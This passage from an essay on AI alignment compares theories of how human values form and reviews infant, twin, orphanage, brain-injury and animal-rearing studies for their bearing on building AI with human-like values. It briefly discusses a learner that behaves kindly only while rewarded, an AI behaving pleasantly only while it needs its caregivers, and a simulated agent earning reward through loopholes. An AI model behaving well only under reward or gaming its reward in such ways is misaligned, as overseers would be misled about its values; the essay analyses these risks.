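Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. They also assume that the cortex starts out nearly random and that the genome supplies only fairly simple rewards, but they pay more attention to what the brain learns from those rewards. In their standard example, a baby's reflexes happen to bring some juice to its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, such as reaching for something that looks like juice. As the child learns to plan, this tendency begins to influence its plans whenever juice is relevant. A shard is a learned influence of this kind, active only in some situations. On this theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards whose influences compete and combine.

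The child therefore comes to want juice or friends, and doesn't have to want reward itself. That would explain why most adults don't want to spend their lives on a drug that feels wonderful. A shard can also lead a person to avoid experiences that would weaken it. Someone who values honesty, for example, may turn down a job that rewards lying. Byrnes, with a different emphasis, thinks that people quickly unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. Both could be true, since a value would last longest in people who avoid the situations that would weaken it.

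Nick Bostrom had described the process more generally in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Humans start with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with dispositions to acquire further values from experience. A man's genes dispose him to come to love someone, but they don't specify whom. Bostrom called this process value accretion, and he was pessimistic about imitating it. The dispositions evolved over a long time, may be complicated, and fit the human brain in particular. He thought they would be hard to use in anything but an emulation, and that anyone who could make a good emulation might as well start with an adult brain, which already has its values.

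That is a direct argument for the snapshot route, and Byrnes's work is a bet against it. If the dispositions fit into a few thousand lines, somebody may eventually write them down. The genome has only about 25,000 genes for the entire body, which also puts some limit on how complicated the dispositions can be. But evolution did not select for making them easy to read, and nobody has yet written down even one human social instinct in full.

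### Whether kind parents are enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the idea of raising a machine with love in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. He argued that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to detect the cold and trigger the fur's growth. Similarly, a child who becomes kind because its parents are kind must have inborn machinery for responding that way. The parents' kindness is like a lever on a machine, which people can see but may forget does nothing once detached.

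Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a later version of this argument in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that some children learn cruelty and others learn kindness, but that the human brain is predisposed to both, and that an AI in a human kindergarten wouldn't respond as a child does. They cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which they think failed because human nature isn't that malleable. The example is weak evidence at best, since fear and poverty may also have made Soviet citizens less selfless.

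Their argument refutes one plan, which is to take a learner with no social drives, treat it well and expect gratitude. Byrnes and Cannell agree with them on this. The argument doesn't refute installing the drives first, because good treatment would then have something to act on. Nor does it refute growing a brain from the genome, which would produce the machinery for those drives even if nobody understood it.

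The argument also doesn't show how much inborn machinery is needed. Yudkowsky's comparison with fur suggests a dedicated mechanism that makes children kind if their parents are. But a general learning rule and a reward for pleasing people would produce the same pattern, because a kind home gives the child more chances to earn the reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares also dismiss learning by imitation. They write that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk, so one that imitates human traits needn't have them. It is fair to warn that an AI can perform a trait without having it, but the argument is less convincing for values than for drunkenness, which depends on alcohol in the blood. If a machine kept choosing honesty when lying would help it and nobody could find out, it would be odd to insist that it was only imitating an honest person.

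### Twenty kind acts

A toy calculation shows how drives and upbringing depend on each other. Let V be how attractive a learner finds acting kindly, starting at 0. After each kind act, V moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r that followed:

V ← V + α(r − V), with α = 0.1

If the learner has a social drive and its kind acts please people, r = 1. V is then 0.1 after the first act, 0.19 after the second, and 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n acts, so it is about 0.88 after 20.

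A learner without the drive, given the same upbringing, performs the same 20 acts and sees the same smiles, but the smiles aren't rewarding. Because r = 0 every time, V stays at 0, which illustrates Yudkowsky's argument in numbers. V would also stay at 0 in a learner that had the drive but grew up among people who never reacted to anything it did, so V changes only when a learner has both the drive and a kind home.

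The builder could also give the learner without the drive a different reward, such as extra computing time for each kind act. V would again reach 0.88, but the learner would be kind only as long as the rewards continued, like the bookkeeper who is honest only because of the auditors.

Suppose the first learner then starts a job where it answers requests all day and never finds out how anyone felt. Its social drive still works, but nothing triggers it any more, so its kind acts now bring r = 0. After 20 more of them, V has fallen from 0.88 to about 0.11.

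Real people don't lose their kindness after 20 unthanked acts, so the toy model must leave out something important. One omission is the reward people can get just by thinking. In Byrnes's model, imagining a friend's relief or good opinion brings some of the reward that the real thing would. If imagination alone supplied r = 0.3, V would fall only to about 0.37 after 20 unthanked acts and never go below 0.3.

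The toy model also uses the same learning rate, α, for adults and children. If α dropped to 0.01 after childhood, the 20 unrewarded acts would lower V only from 0.88 to 0.72. Setting α to zero then would keep the kindness forever, but it would have the same drawback as running a copied brain without plasticity.

The toy learner also can't choose how it acts, whereas a real one might avoid thankless work, as shard theory suggests. The toy learner can't reason that a kind act is right whether or not it feels good. And V is a prediction of reward, which is not quite the same as caring about somebody for their own sake.

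### If the drives are slightly wrong

In the toy model, an error in the strength of the social drive does limited damage. If the drive gives r = 0.9 instead of 1, V ends up at 0.79 instead of 0.88, which is probably within the range of ordinary people. An error in sign is much worse. If the drive works properly except that it treats one person in twenty as an enemy, pleasing those people gives r = −1. The average reward is still 0.9, so a learner with a single V for everybody would again reach 0.79. But if the learner keeps a separate V for those people, that V falls to −0.88. A test that averaged over everyone would show a slight loss of kindness and could miss the cruelty toward 5% of people.

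None of the four accounts comes with a precise prediction about such errors, but each of them implies something.

| Account | Main source of a mind's particular values | Likely effect of a slightly wrong inborn part |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Many inborn drives, which learning attaches to concepts | Small for an error in strength, large if the mind misjudges who is a person or who is a friend |
| Shard theory | Tendencies that early rewards strengthened | A different mix of values, which may then protect itself |
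| Cannell | Surroundings and culture | Little if the crude signal still finds the right concept, serious if it attaches to the wrong one |
| Bostrom | Experience, acting on complicated dispositions | Different values from the same upbringing, in ways that are hard to foresee |

Cannell's account tolerates the most error in the inborn signal, which only has to be good enough to find its target. A gosling that imprints on a boot shows how such a system fails. The gosling learns normally and becomes fully attached, but to the wrong object, and more practice after the critical period won't correct the mistake.

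Byrnes is less optimistic. He expects that brain-like learners with a thousand different reward functions could end up with a thousand wildly different ideas of what is good. He adds that they might behave alike for a while, because almost any goal is easier to reach with allies and resources. A growing mind that needs its caregivers has good reasons to be pleasant to them whatever its drives are, so good behavior in childhood is weak evidence that the builder got the drives right. It would be safer to raise many copies of the learner in simulation, each with a small deliberate error in a different drive, and see which errors matter once the copies no longer need anyone's help.

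## What infants, twins, deprivation and brain injury show about the origin of values

Because nobody can test these accounts by raising children with altered drives, researchers can study babies who have had little time to learn, compare twins, and follow people who missed part of a normal upbringing or had damage to part of the brain.

### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment with babies in 2007. Infants watched a toy with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character then pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The team concluded that people are born able to judge others by how they treat a third party. If so, a newborn's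 brain already contains the beginnings of a preference for kindness.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may just like whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested the two explanations against each other in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and found that the climber's gaze mattered. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked up the hill, which made its goal clearer.

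Other laboratories then had trouble replicating the result at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In the largest attempt, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants across 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the helper and hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper. The others saw a control version in which the characters pushed a lifeless object. If about half the infants were in each group, the margin of error is around six percentage points, so a slight preference is possible, but not one close to the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment.

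Two newer studies found a preference by measuring where babies looked instead of what they reached for. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies two animations side by side. In one, a grey ball seemed to struggle up a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of 18 babies looked longer at the helping, with average looking times of 45.6 seconds for the helping and 30.1 for the hindering. When the first ball was inert, with no apparent goal, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. A preregistered repeat of the first version with new babies also found that 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. The researchers couldn't repeat the inert-ball control because the lead researcher moved university and lost access to newborns.

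Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested babies at home over video calls. A puppet bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The preference was much weaker when one rabbit acted out of character on one of its five turns. When the odd act came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and when it came first, 35 of 69 did. Real people, including parents, also act inconsistently, so an infant who can't cope with one lapse in five would struggle to form opinions of them.

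Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they succeeded where the 37 laboratories failed. Earlier studies had found a stronger effect with the ball than with the hill, so the team had chosen the ball in advance. Reaching is a single choice, often made in front of a stranger, whereas looking goes on for half a minute. The large study also took place soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when babies may have been unusually wary of new people. All of these explanations are possible, but the experiment didn't compare balls with hills or looking with reaching, so it can't show which difference mattered. The successes also come from a fairly small group of researchers, and Hamlin co-authored the original experiment and both looking studies.

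The results fit together best if babies notice helping early but don't yet reliably favour helpers. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the visual system itself may pick out certain patterns of movement between two agents, much like the crude inborn detectors in Byrnes's account. The newborns were also drawn more to a ball that approached another ball than to one that backed away, and approaching somebody isn't a moral act. So the babies may have been attracted to agents that move in step with each other, as they do in helping.

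Looking time can't settle the matter because researchers interpret it in opposite ways. Studies of fairness, such as *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, treat a long look as a sign of surprise, while the helper studies treat it as a sign that the child likes what it sees. Woo and colleagues use both interpretations in one experiment, surprise while the puppets act and preference when they stand side by side. *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* adds that infants have looked longer at consistent social behaviour in some studies and at inconsistent behaviour in others. Even a clear preference for looking at a helper wouldn't show that a baby would give up a toy to help someone, because looking requires no sacrifice.

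A brain grown from the genome would come with any inborn attention to helping. Someone raising an artificial learner might have to add it, but it should be fairly easy to build a detector for when one thing pushes another in the direction it was already trying to go. Making the learner care about what it detects is harder, and the infant studies provide little evidence about how that happens. They matter even less for copying an adult, whose brain has already made whatever use it could of the early signals.

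### What twins can and can't reveal

Twins give a way to estimate how much genes contribute to the differences between people. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The standard method assumes that both kinds of twins share their homes to the same degree. It divides the variation in a trait into h² for genes, c² for the shared environment (anything that makes twins in one family alike) and e² for everything else. The two kinds of twins should then correlate as follows:

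r_identical = h² + c²,  r_fraternal = ½h² + c²

Solving these gives h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal), c² = 2r_fraternal − r_identical and e² = 1 − r_identical. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (Plomin, 2023) cites a 1963 review of intelligence tests with average correlations of 0.87 for identical twins and 0.53 for fraternal twins. These give 68% for genes, 19% for the shared environment and 13% for the rest. Across all published twin studies, behavioural traits are about 50% heritable on average. For personality, growing up in the same home does little to make twins alike.

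Values follow the same broad pattern. In a 2020 review of twin studies of values, Twito and Knafo-Noam found a moderate genetic contribution, a small one from the shared home, and a large remainder that twins don't share. Some of that remainder is measurement error. If identical twins' scores on a value correlate at 0.40, the standard calculation attributes the other 60% of the variation to experiences the twins don't share. But if people's own scores correlate at 0.75 when they retake the test two weeks later, 25 of those 60 percentage points come from people answering inconsistently.

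The method has other weak points. Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which makes genes look more important. Genes look less important when couples resemble each other, because their fraternal twins share more genetic variants than they would if couples paired at random. An earlier German study of authoritarian attitudes found correlations of 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, after correction for measurement error. The usual formula gives 56% for genes and 32% for the shared environment. If fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant genetic differences instead of 50%, the same correlations would give 70% and 18%.

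Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, dealt with this by including twins' parents and other siblings, in a sample of 5,089 people from 1,440 German families. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others, usually with one's own on top. Both are attitudes to society and only partly overlap with values as this comparison uses the term, but they are close to Schwartz's values of tradition and power.

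Genes accounted for similar shares of the variation in authoritarianism and social dominance. Parents also had a non-genetic influence on authoritarianism, but a negligible one on social dominance. Authoritarian parents tended to pass on both the genes and a home that encouraged the same attitude, and this overlap accounted for about 17% of the variation in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. Experiences that twins didn't share accounted for 37% of the variation in social dominance but only 14% in authoritarianism. Kandler and colleagues suggest that obedience and religious tradition matter a good deal within a family, while people mostly express a taste for dominance outside it. Each scale had only four questions, and the answers to them weren't very consistent with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

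This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to give a machine good values by raising it well. A preference for ranking above others is arguably the one to worry about most in a powerful machine, and German parents had no detectable influence on it beyond the genes they passed on. But these parents weren't all trying to lower it, and none could reward a child's thoughts directly, so a builder who did both might do better.

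Two people with the same genes and the same parents still end up with different priorities, and nobody knows exactly why. Copying an adult brain avoids this problem because a scan could preserve the result of a person's experiences, even if nobody knows which ones mattered.

### What everyone shares

Heritability describes differences within one population, so it doesn't measure the effect of causes that act equally on every member. For example, all the twins in the German study presumably learned German, so there would be no differences in whether they speak it for genes or upbringing to explain.

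The same applies to inborn drives, as the toy model of kind acts shows. In that model, a learner's attraction to kindness after n rewarded acts is r(1 − 0.9ⁿ), where r is the strength of its social drive. If everybody has r = 1, but some homes reward 10 kind acts and others 40, attraction to kindness ranges from 0.65 to 0.99. Heritability is zero because all the differences come from the homes, yet without the drive everyone would score 0. If instead every home rewards 20 acts and r varies genetically from 0.8 to 1.2, heritability is 100%, although a child whose kind acts were never rewarded would also score 0.

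Every twin in these studies had a human brain and grew up among people, but an artificial learner could lack both. Twin studies therefore can't show whether a builder can safely leave out a drive that all humans have, or a kind of care that nearly all children get.

A twin study inside one country may also find little effect of the home even if the country's schools, laws and stories shape everyone's values. The small effect of shared homes is therefore poor evidence against Cannell's view that a learner's surroundings mostly determine what kind of mind it becomes.

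### Miller's case against shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He took the theory to mean that people inherit a few crude rewards, presumably the same for everyone, and build all their other values from experience. In that case, genes should matter less as a child gains experience. Miller objected that values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He added that brain scans show genetic influence on the cortex as well as on deeper regions, which seems to contradict the theory's assumption that the cortex starts out random.

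In the discussion under the essay, one of shard theory's developers said he had always assumed that genes explain about half the variation in values. He said the theory was about how genes exert their influence and predicted no particular heritability. Byrnes, whose account shares the assumption about the cortex, argued that he would expect heritability to rise with age. A child whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing won't hold those ideas if her upbringing is so sheltered that she never encounters them. As an adult, she encounters more ideas and keeps the ones that suit her. Byrnes also said that the cortex is random only locally and that its large-scale layout is inborn, much as an untrained artificial network already has its layers in place.

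These replies seem right about heritability. A commenter also noted that inherited differences in curiosity, or in how fast different parts of the brain learn, could produce large differences between adults even if their values are all learned. The evidence on how heritability changes with age is more mixed than either side implied. Plomin reports that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 40% in childhood to over 60% in adulthood, but intelligence isn't a value. Kandler and colleagues cite an earlier study that found genes had little effect on political conservatism in adolescence but a substantial effect after 21. They predicted a similar rise for authoritarianism and social dominance between the ages of about 15 and 27, but didn't find one.

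Miller's second argument doesn't depend on twins. According to shard theory, the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because it can't scan the brain to find where the concept of death has formed. Miller answered that evolution produced spines and retinas without the genome scanning for them either. The comparison is imperfect, because a spine grows in the same place in every embryo, but a learned concept doesn't form in the same place in every brain. This is Byrnes's symbol grounding problem again, and neither he nor shard theory rules out that an indirect mechanism could solve it.

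His most useful suggestion for a builder is to look for drives as evolutionary psychologists do, by asking what problem a disposition solved, such as recognising relatives or catching cheats. A builder who starts with what a genome could plausibly wire up may never think to include a drive for either.

Heritable differences between people are also a natural experiment on slightly altered drives. If genes shape values through drives, then millions of people already have somewhat unusual drives, and most of them become ordinary adults. That is reassuring about small errors in an AI's drives. But natural selection has been removing the most harmful genetic variants, and an engineer's mistakes would not have gone through that screening.

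### The Bucharest orphanages

When the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began around 2000, Romania kept tens of thousands of children in institutions and had almost no foster care. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues recruited 136 children aged about 6 to 31 months. They paid for a new foster care programme, assigned half the children to it at random and left the rest in usual care. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of adopted and unadopted children, because families may choose to adopt healthier or friendlier children.

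Foster care helped in many ways. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group, 73 in the group assigned to the usual care, and 109 among local children who had never lived in an institution. Foster children also formed secure attachments to their caregivers more often than children in the usual-care group.

The finding closest to values came years later, in 2015, when Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues reported on callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings. At around age 12, children who had started life in institutions had more of these traits than those who had always lived in families. Foster care made no clear difference overall, but boys assigned to it were less callous than boys who weren't. The programme had encouraged foster parents to respond to children's distress, and the researchers think this mattered.

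An effect that appears in only one sex can easily arise by chance, especially with a few dozen boys in the comparison. A replication would help, but nobody should want the conditions it would require. Many children in the usual-care group also later moved from institutions to families, which would make the benefit of foster care look smaller than it was.

These children had human genomes and, as far as anyone knows, ordinary drives. They resemble the toy learner that has a social drive but lives among people who never react to it. The toy model predicts that such a learner will develop no kindness, which is clearly too pessimistic, since most of the children didn't become callous. Perhaps they learned enough from the other children and the occasional attentive nurse. Besides affection, the children also lacked things such as play, conversation and sometimes adequate food, so the trial can't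 isolate the effect of a caregiver's warmth.

In the genome-based form of the developmental route, even a perfectly simulated newborn would need care. If its makers ran it for months with nobody to hold it or answer its cries, it could be worse off than an infant in one of those institutions. An artificial learner with human-like social drives would probably need responsive company for the same reason. A copied adult would start with the benefits of whatever childhood the original had, but the trial did not test what isolation would do to an adult mind.

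### When experience has to arrive

In the Bucharest trial, children placed in foster care before about age two were more likely to form secure attachments, and earlier placement was also associated with higher IQ at four and a half. For language, the important age seemed to be closer to 15 months. A separate study of Romanian children adopted in Britain found that those who had spent less than six months in an institution fared about as well as British adoptees, while many who had stayed longer had lasting social difficulties. Neither study randomized the age at placement, and the different cut-offs suggest several overlapping sensitive periods rather than a single one. The Bucharest trial didn't establish a cut-off age for callous-unemotional traits.

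Critical periods are much clearer in animals. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. When they reopened it, very few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens were nearly blind in it, though the eye itself was fine. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had hardly any effect.

Later research found that the period in the visual cortex opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature, so it depends on the state of the circuit as well as on age. Researchers have delayed it in mice by interfering with inhibition and started it early with drugs that strengthen inhibition. The period closes partly because a mesh of proteins and sugars forms around those neurons. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats in 2002, closing one eye changed the rats' visual cortex as it does in young rats.

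There is some evidence for a similar period in social learning. Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues (2019) kept mice with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another, then let them choose between the two. Young mice preferred the bedding they associated with company. Adults didn't, unless they had earlier been given MDMA, which restored this kind of learning for at least two weeks. The experiment shows that the same social experience can create a lasting preference at one age but not at another. However, a preference for bedding is a very simple kind of value, and nobody has found a comparable age limit for learning honesty or compassion in humans.

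A builder who grows a mind would have to get this timing right, or find out which periods matter by trying different schedules. Artificial networks can also have critical periods, though for different reasons. Unlike a parent, the builder could try again from a copy saved before the period closed.

In a scanned adult brain, the relevant sensitive periods should already have closed. The scan has to record whatever keeps them closed, including the mesh around neurons, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. A copy without this mesh might have an adult's memories, but parts of its brain might be as impressionable as a child's. A friendly hour-long conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would most questionnaires.

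### Damage before and after values form

In 1999, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two people whose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, was damaged before they were old enough to learn right from wrong. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a brain tumour removed at 3 months. Both recovered well at first and grew up in stable homes with educated parents and well-behaved siblings. Both later lied and stole, showed little guilt, and didn't respond to punishment or repeated attempts at treatment. They had roughly normal intelligence, but when tested at 20 and 23, they reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

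People who injure the same brain area in adulthood can also become irresponsible and inconsiderate, and many lose jobs and marriages. But they usually still know the social rules and can explain why an act would be wrong. The two patients with early damage seemed never to have learned the rules or the reasons behind them.

Two patients could easily be exceptions, so Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) studied a larger, though still small, group. They asked people whether they would break moral rules or hurt somebody for their own benefit in simple imaginary situations. Patients whose damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part) occurred in childhood approved of such acts more often than healthy people did, while those whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected them about as often as healthy people did.

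In the toy model, this roughly corresponds to when the learning rate, α, is lost. If α is zero from birth, the attraction to kindness stays at 0 even in a loving home, whereas if α becomes zero after 20 rewarded acts, the attraction stays at 0.88. So this part of the cortex may be needed more for acquiring moral values than for storing them. The toy model doesn't explain why adults with the damage behave badly, since in the model they would stay kind. They probably need the region to apply their values when they are making a decision and are tempted to act against them.

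The two early cases pose a problem for any plan that concentrates on drives and caregivers. As far as anyone could tell, these patients had an intact hypothalamus and brainstem, and they had good parents. They lacked part of the cortex that connects innate drives with upbringing. A builder following Byrnes could write a perfect set of social instincts, provide a devoted family, and still fail because the learner's cortex had no good equivalent of that region. Byrnes's account leaves room for this, since it gives the learning subsystem a large role, but the cases show how heavily the account depends on that subsystem.

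A copy of an adult brain can tolerate such a fault somewhat better, because the original person has already done the learning. But the copy might answer moral questions correctly and still choose money over what it had said was right. If its choices didn't match its moral opinions, the lower middle of the prefrontal cortex would be a sensible first place to look for damage.

These patients provide only limited evidence. Tumours and accidents often damage more than one brain region, and doctors tend to write up children who turned out badly. Researchers might never hear about a child whose brain reorganised itself after the damage and who grew up kind.

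### Psychopathy

Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with manipulative and often antisocial behaviour. Psychopaths have no obvious injury, and many grew up in ordinary homes. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also gave their questions to people with psychopathy. They approved of harming others for their own benefit, much as the patients with early brain damage did. Other researchers have found that psychopathic offenders' judgements of moral dilemmas are close to normal. The result may depend on whether the question mentions what the person stands to gain.

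The callous part of psychopathy seems to be quite heritable. Viding, Blair and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins in Britain and estimated in 2005 that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between extremely callous-unemotional children and the average. The shared home had no detectable influence. These results describe British homes as they were, so a different kind of home could still help.

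An American adoption study suggests that some homes can offset an inherited risk of callousness. Hyde, Waller and colleagues (2016) followed 561 children adopted soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers reported more antisocial behaviour of their own were more callous at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with them. But the link was weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. A child with a weak social drive may therefore need stronger encouragement. In the toy model, a child with r = 0.5 never gets past 0.5, however many kind acts it performs, unless somebody's enthusiastic response makes each one more rewarding.

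Psychopathy shows that a mind can be fully human in its language, intelligence and upbringing and still care very little about other people. This is a problem for a developer who relies on ordered training alone, because a mind can converse fluently without the concern for others that he most wants. It is also a problem for anyone who grows minds from randomly chosen human genomes, because a small share of them would probably turn out this way even in good homes. With a snapshot, the danger lies mainly in the choice of original, since a psychopath can be charming and might be very keen to be copied many times.

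### Chimpanzees and wolves in human homes

Upbringing also has limits when the learner isn't human. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. They dressed and fed the two alike and gave them the same tests. Gua learned to use a spoon and to obey spoken requests, and at first she did better than Donald at several tasks. She never learned to speak, but Donald began to imitate her food barks, which may be one reason the Kelloggs ended the experiment.

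Gua's human upbringing lasted only nine months, and she was still affectionate when it ended. Adult chimpanzees are harder to manage. Travis, a chimpanzee who had lived with people in Connecticut since infancy, ate at the table and had appeared in television commercials. In 2009, at about 14, he attacked a friend of his owner and left her blind and without hands. We can't tell from one attack how often such upbringings fail, and humans often commit violence against people they know too. But few people who work with chimpanzees would trust an adult one just because it had a happy childhood.

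Chimpanzees differ from children in so many ways that Gua's case is hard to interpret. She may have lacked the drives for human values, or the ability to learn what people were trying to teach her, or both. Wolves and dogs make a better comparison because they are closely related. Researchers in Budapest hand-raised wolf pups and dog puppies in the same way, with constant human company. In an attachment test at four months, the dogs behaved differently towards their caregiver and a stranger, while the wolves mostly didn't. When they couldn't get at food, the dogs soon looked back at the person behind them, while the wolves kept trying by themselves.

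More recent work has found a smaller difference between dogs and wolves. In 2022 Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues reported that 23-week-old hand-raised wolves sought out the woman who had raised them more than they did a stranger, and that her presence calmed them. So wolves can become attached to people, but they seem to need more human contact, and earlier, than dogs do. Even then, their owners can't rely on them as they would on a dog. The two species seem to differ more in the strength and timing of several drives than in whether they have one particular drive.

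Neither animal is much of a test for copying an adult human, whose social drives and upbringing are already combined. Copying even a well-raised wolf would produce another wolf. The comparison is a direct warning to anyone raising an artificial learner, because the learner is likely to differ more from a human child than a wolf does from a dog.

An experiment on foxes suggests how large an inborn change is needed to make an animal friendly to people. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and later Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes on a farm in Siberia, selecting those least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them in each generation. They limited human contact so that tameness wouldn't come from training. By the tenth generation, Trut reported, 18% of the pups whined for human attention and licked their handlers like puppies. Critics have pointed out that the founding foxes came from fur farms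 and may already have been fairly tame. Even so, ten generations are too few to have redesigned the fox's brain. The builder of an AI may therefore need to get only a modest number of inborn settings right to make a learner that likes people, though getting a few of them wrong could be enough to make one that doesn't.

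## Growing a brain in simulation from the genome

A builder who doesn't know which inborn settings make a mind friendly could try to get them all by starting from human DNA. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post, proposes the most literal version of this plan, working up from simulated proteins to a simulated embryo. Its writer doesn't expect this to happen soon and thinks ordinary AI research will reach superintelligence first unless a long pause stops it.

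### Whether plasticity gets a builder most of the way

The post's case for growth depends on the claim that any useful emulation must model plasticity anyway. But a builder can imitate adult learning without modelling any genes. The learning rule for Byrnes's predictors, for example, needs only a learning rate and a few measures of activity. Someone could fit a more realistic rule of the same kind to recordings from adult synapses without knowing how a stem cell becomes a neuron, or how a nerve fibre grows from the eye to the right part of the brain.

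Errors also have more chances to multiply when a brain is grown than when it is copied. One cell needs about 36 rounds of doubling to become 86 billion. If a simulation produced 2% too many cells in each round and nothing corrected this, the brain would end up with twice as many neurons as it should have (1.02³⁶ ≈ 2.04). Real embryos correct many such errors, partly by killing surplus neurons, but the builders would have to model those corrections accurately too. A copied adult brain can also have faulty plasticity, but its initial wiring is based on measurements of a real brain.

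The post makes a better argument in a footnote, which is that a simulation can use the same parameters for millions of similar parts, so it needs much less data than a model that describes every part separately. A scan has to measure each synapse, whereas a simulation with a good enough model of a growing cell would produce the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into scanning a brain and "functionalization", which means working out how the scanned parts behave. Growing a brain avoids scanning but makes functionalization harder, because the model must also be accurate for embryonic cells that no adult brain contains.

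### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. There are four possible pairs at each position, so each takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits. Recording an adult brain's wiring takes far more bits than that.

| What is recorded | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.1 billion × 2 bits | 775 megabytes |
| Strength of each synapse | 10¹⁴ × 4 bits | 50 terabytes |
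| Target of each synapse | 10¹⁴ × 37 bits | about 460 terabytes |

The last row follows Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Even if the whole genome described only wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small to list each connection's target. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

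The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size, though not an interesting brain. Zador gives a better example, an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can write that instruction in one line, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation.

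Inherited rules can still produce specific behaviour. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador notes that mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. If a genome can pass on the shape of a burrow without listing individual synapses, it can presumably pass on a social instinct too.

### Small networks that generate large ones

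In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with artificial networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

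A genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training of its own, the generated network was right 94% of the time, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When the genomic network had 1,038 times fewer parameters than the network it generated, accuracy was still 79%.

This inborn skill was narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the digit network on pictures of clothes, it learned somewhat more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to forget digits. A larger network trained on photographs did better when it moved on to house numbers. Its early layers, which detect simple features, were more useful after compression than when the team copied them directly, but its last two layers slowed learning. Compression therefore doesn't automatically separate what is generally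 useful from what suits one task.

Another of their results looks more relevant to values. The team rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward. Without compression, it often earned the reward in odd ways, such as flipping over and sliding on its back. Networks that had been through the bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted faster when the team made gravity 50% stronger. This is weak evidence that a genome keeps the purpose of a behaviour and loses the loopholes, because the compression was only about fivefold and the team tested it on one simulated body. A simple way of running also happened to be what the designers wanted, and cruelty might be just as easy to compress as kindness.

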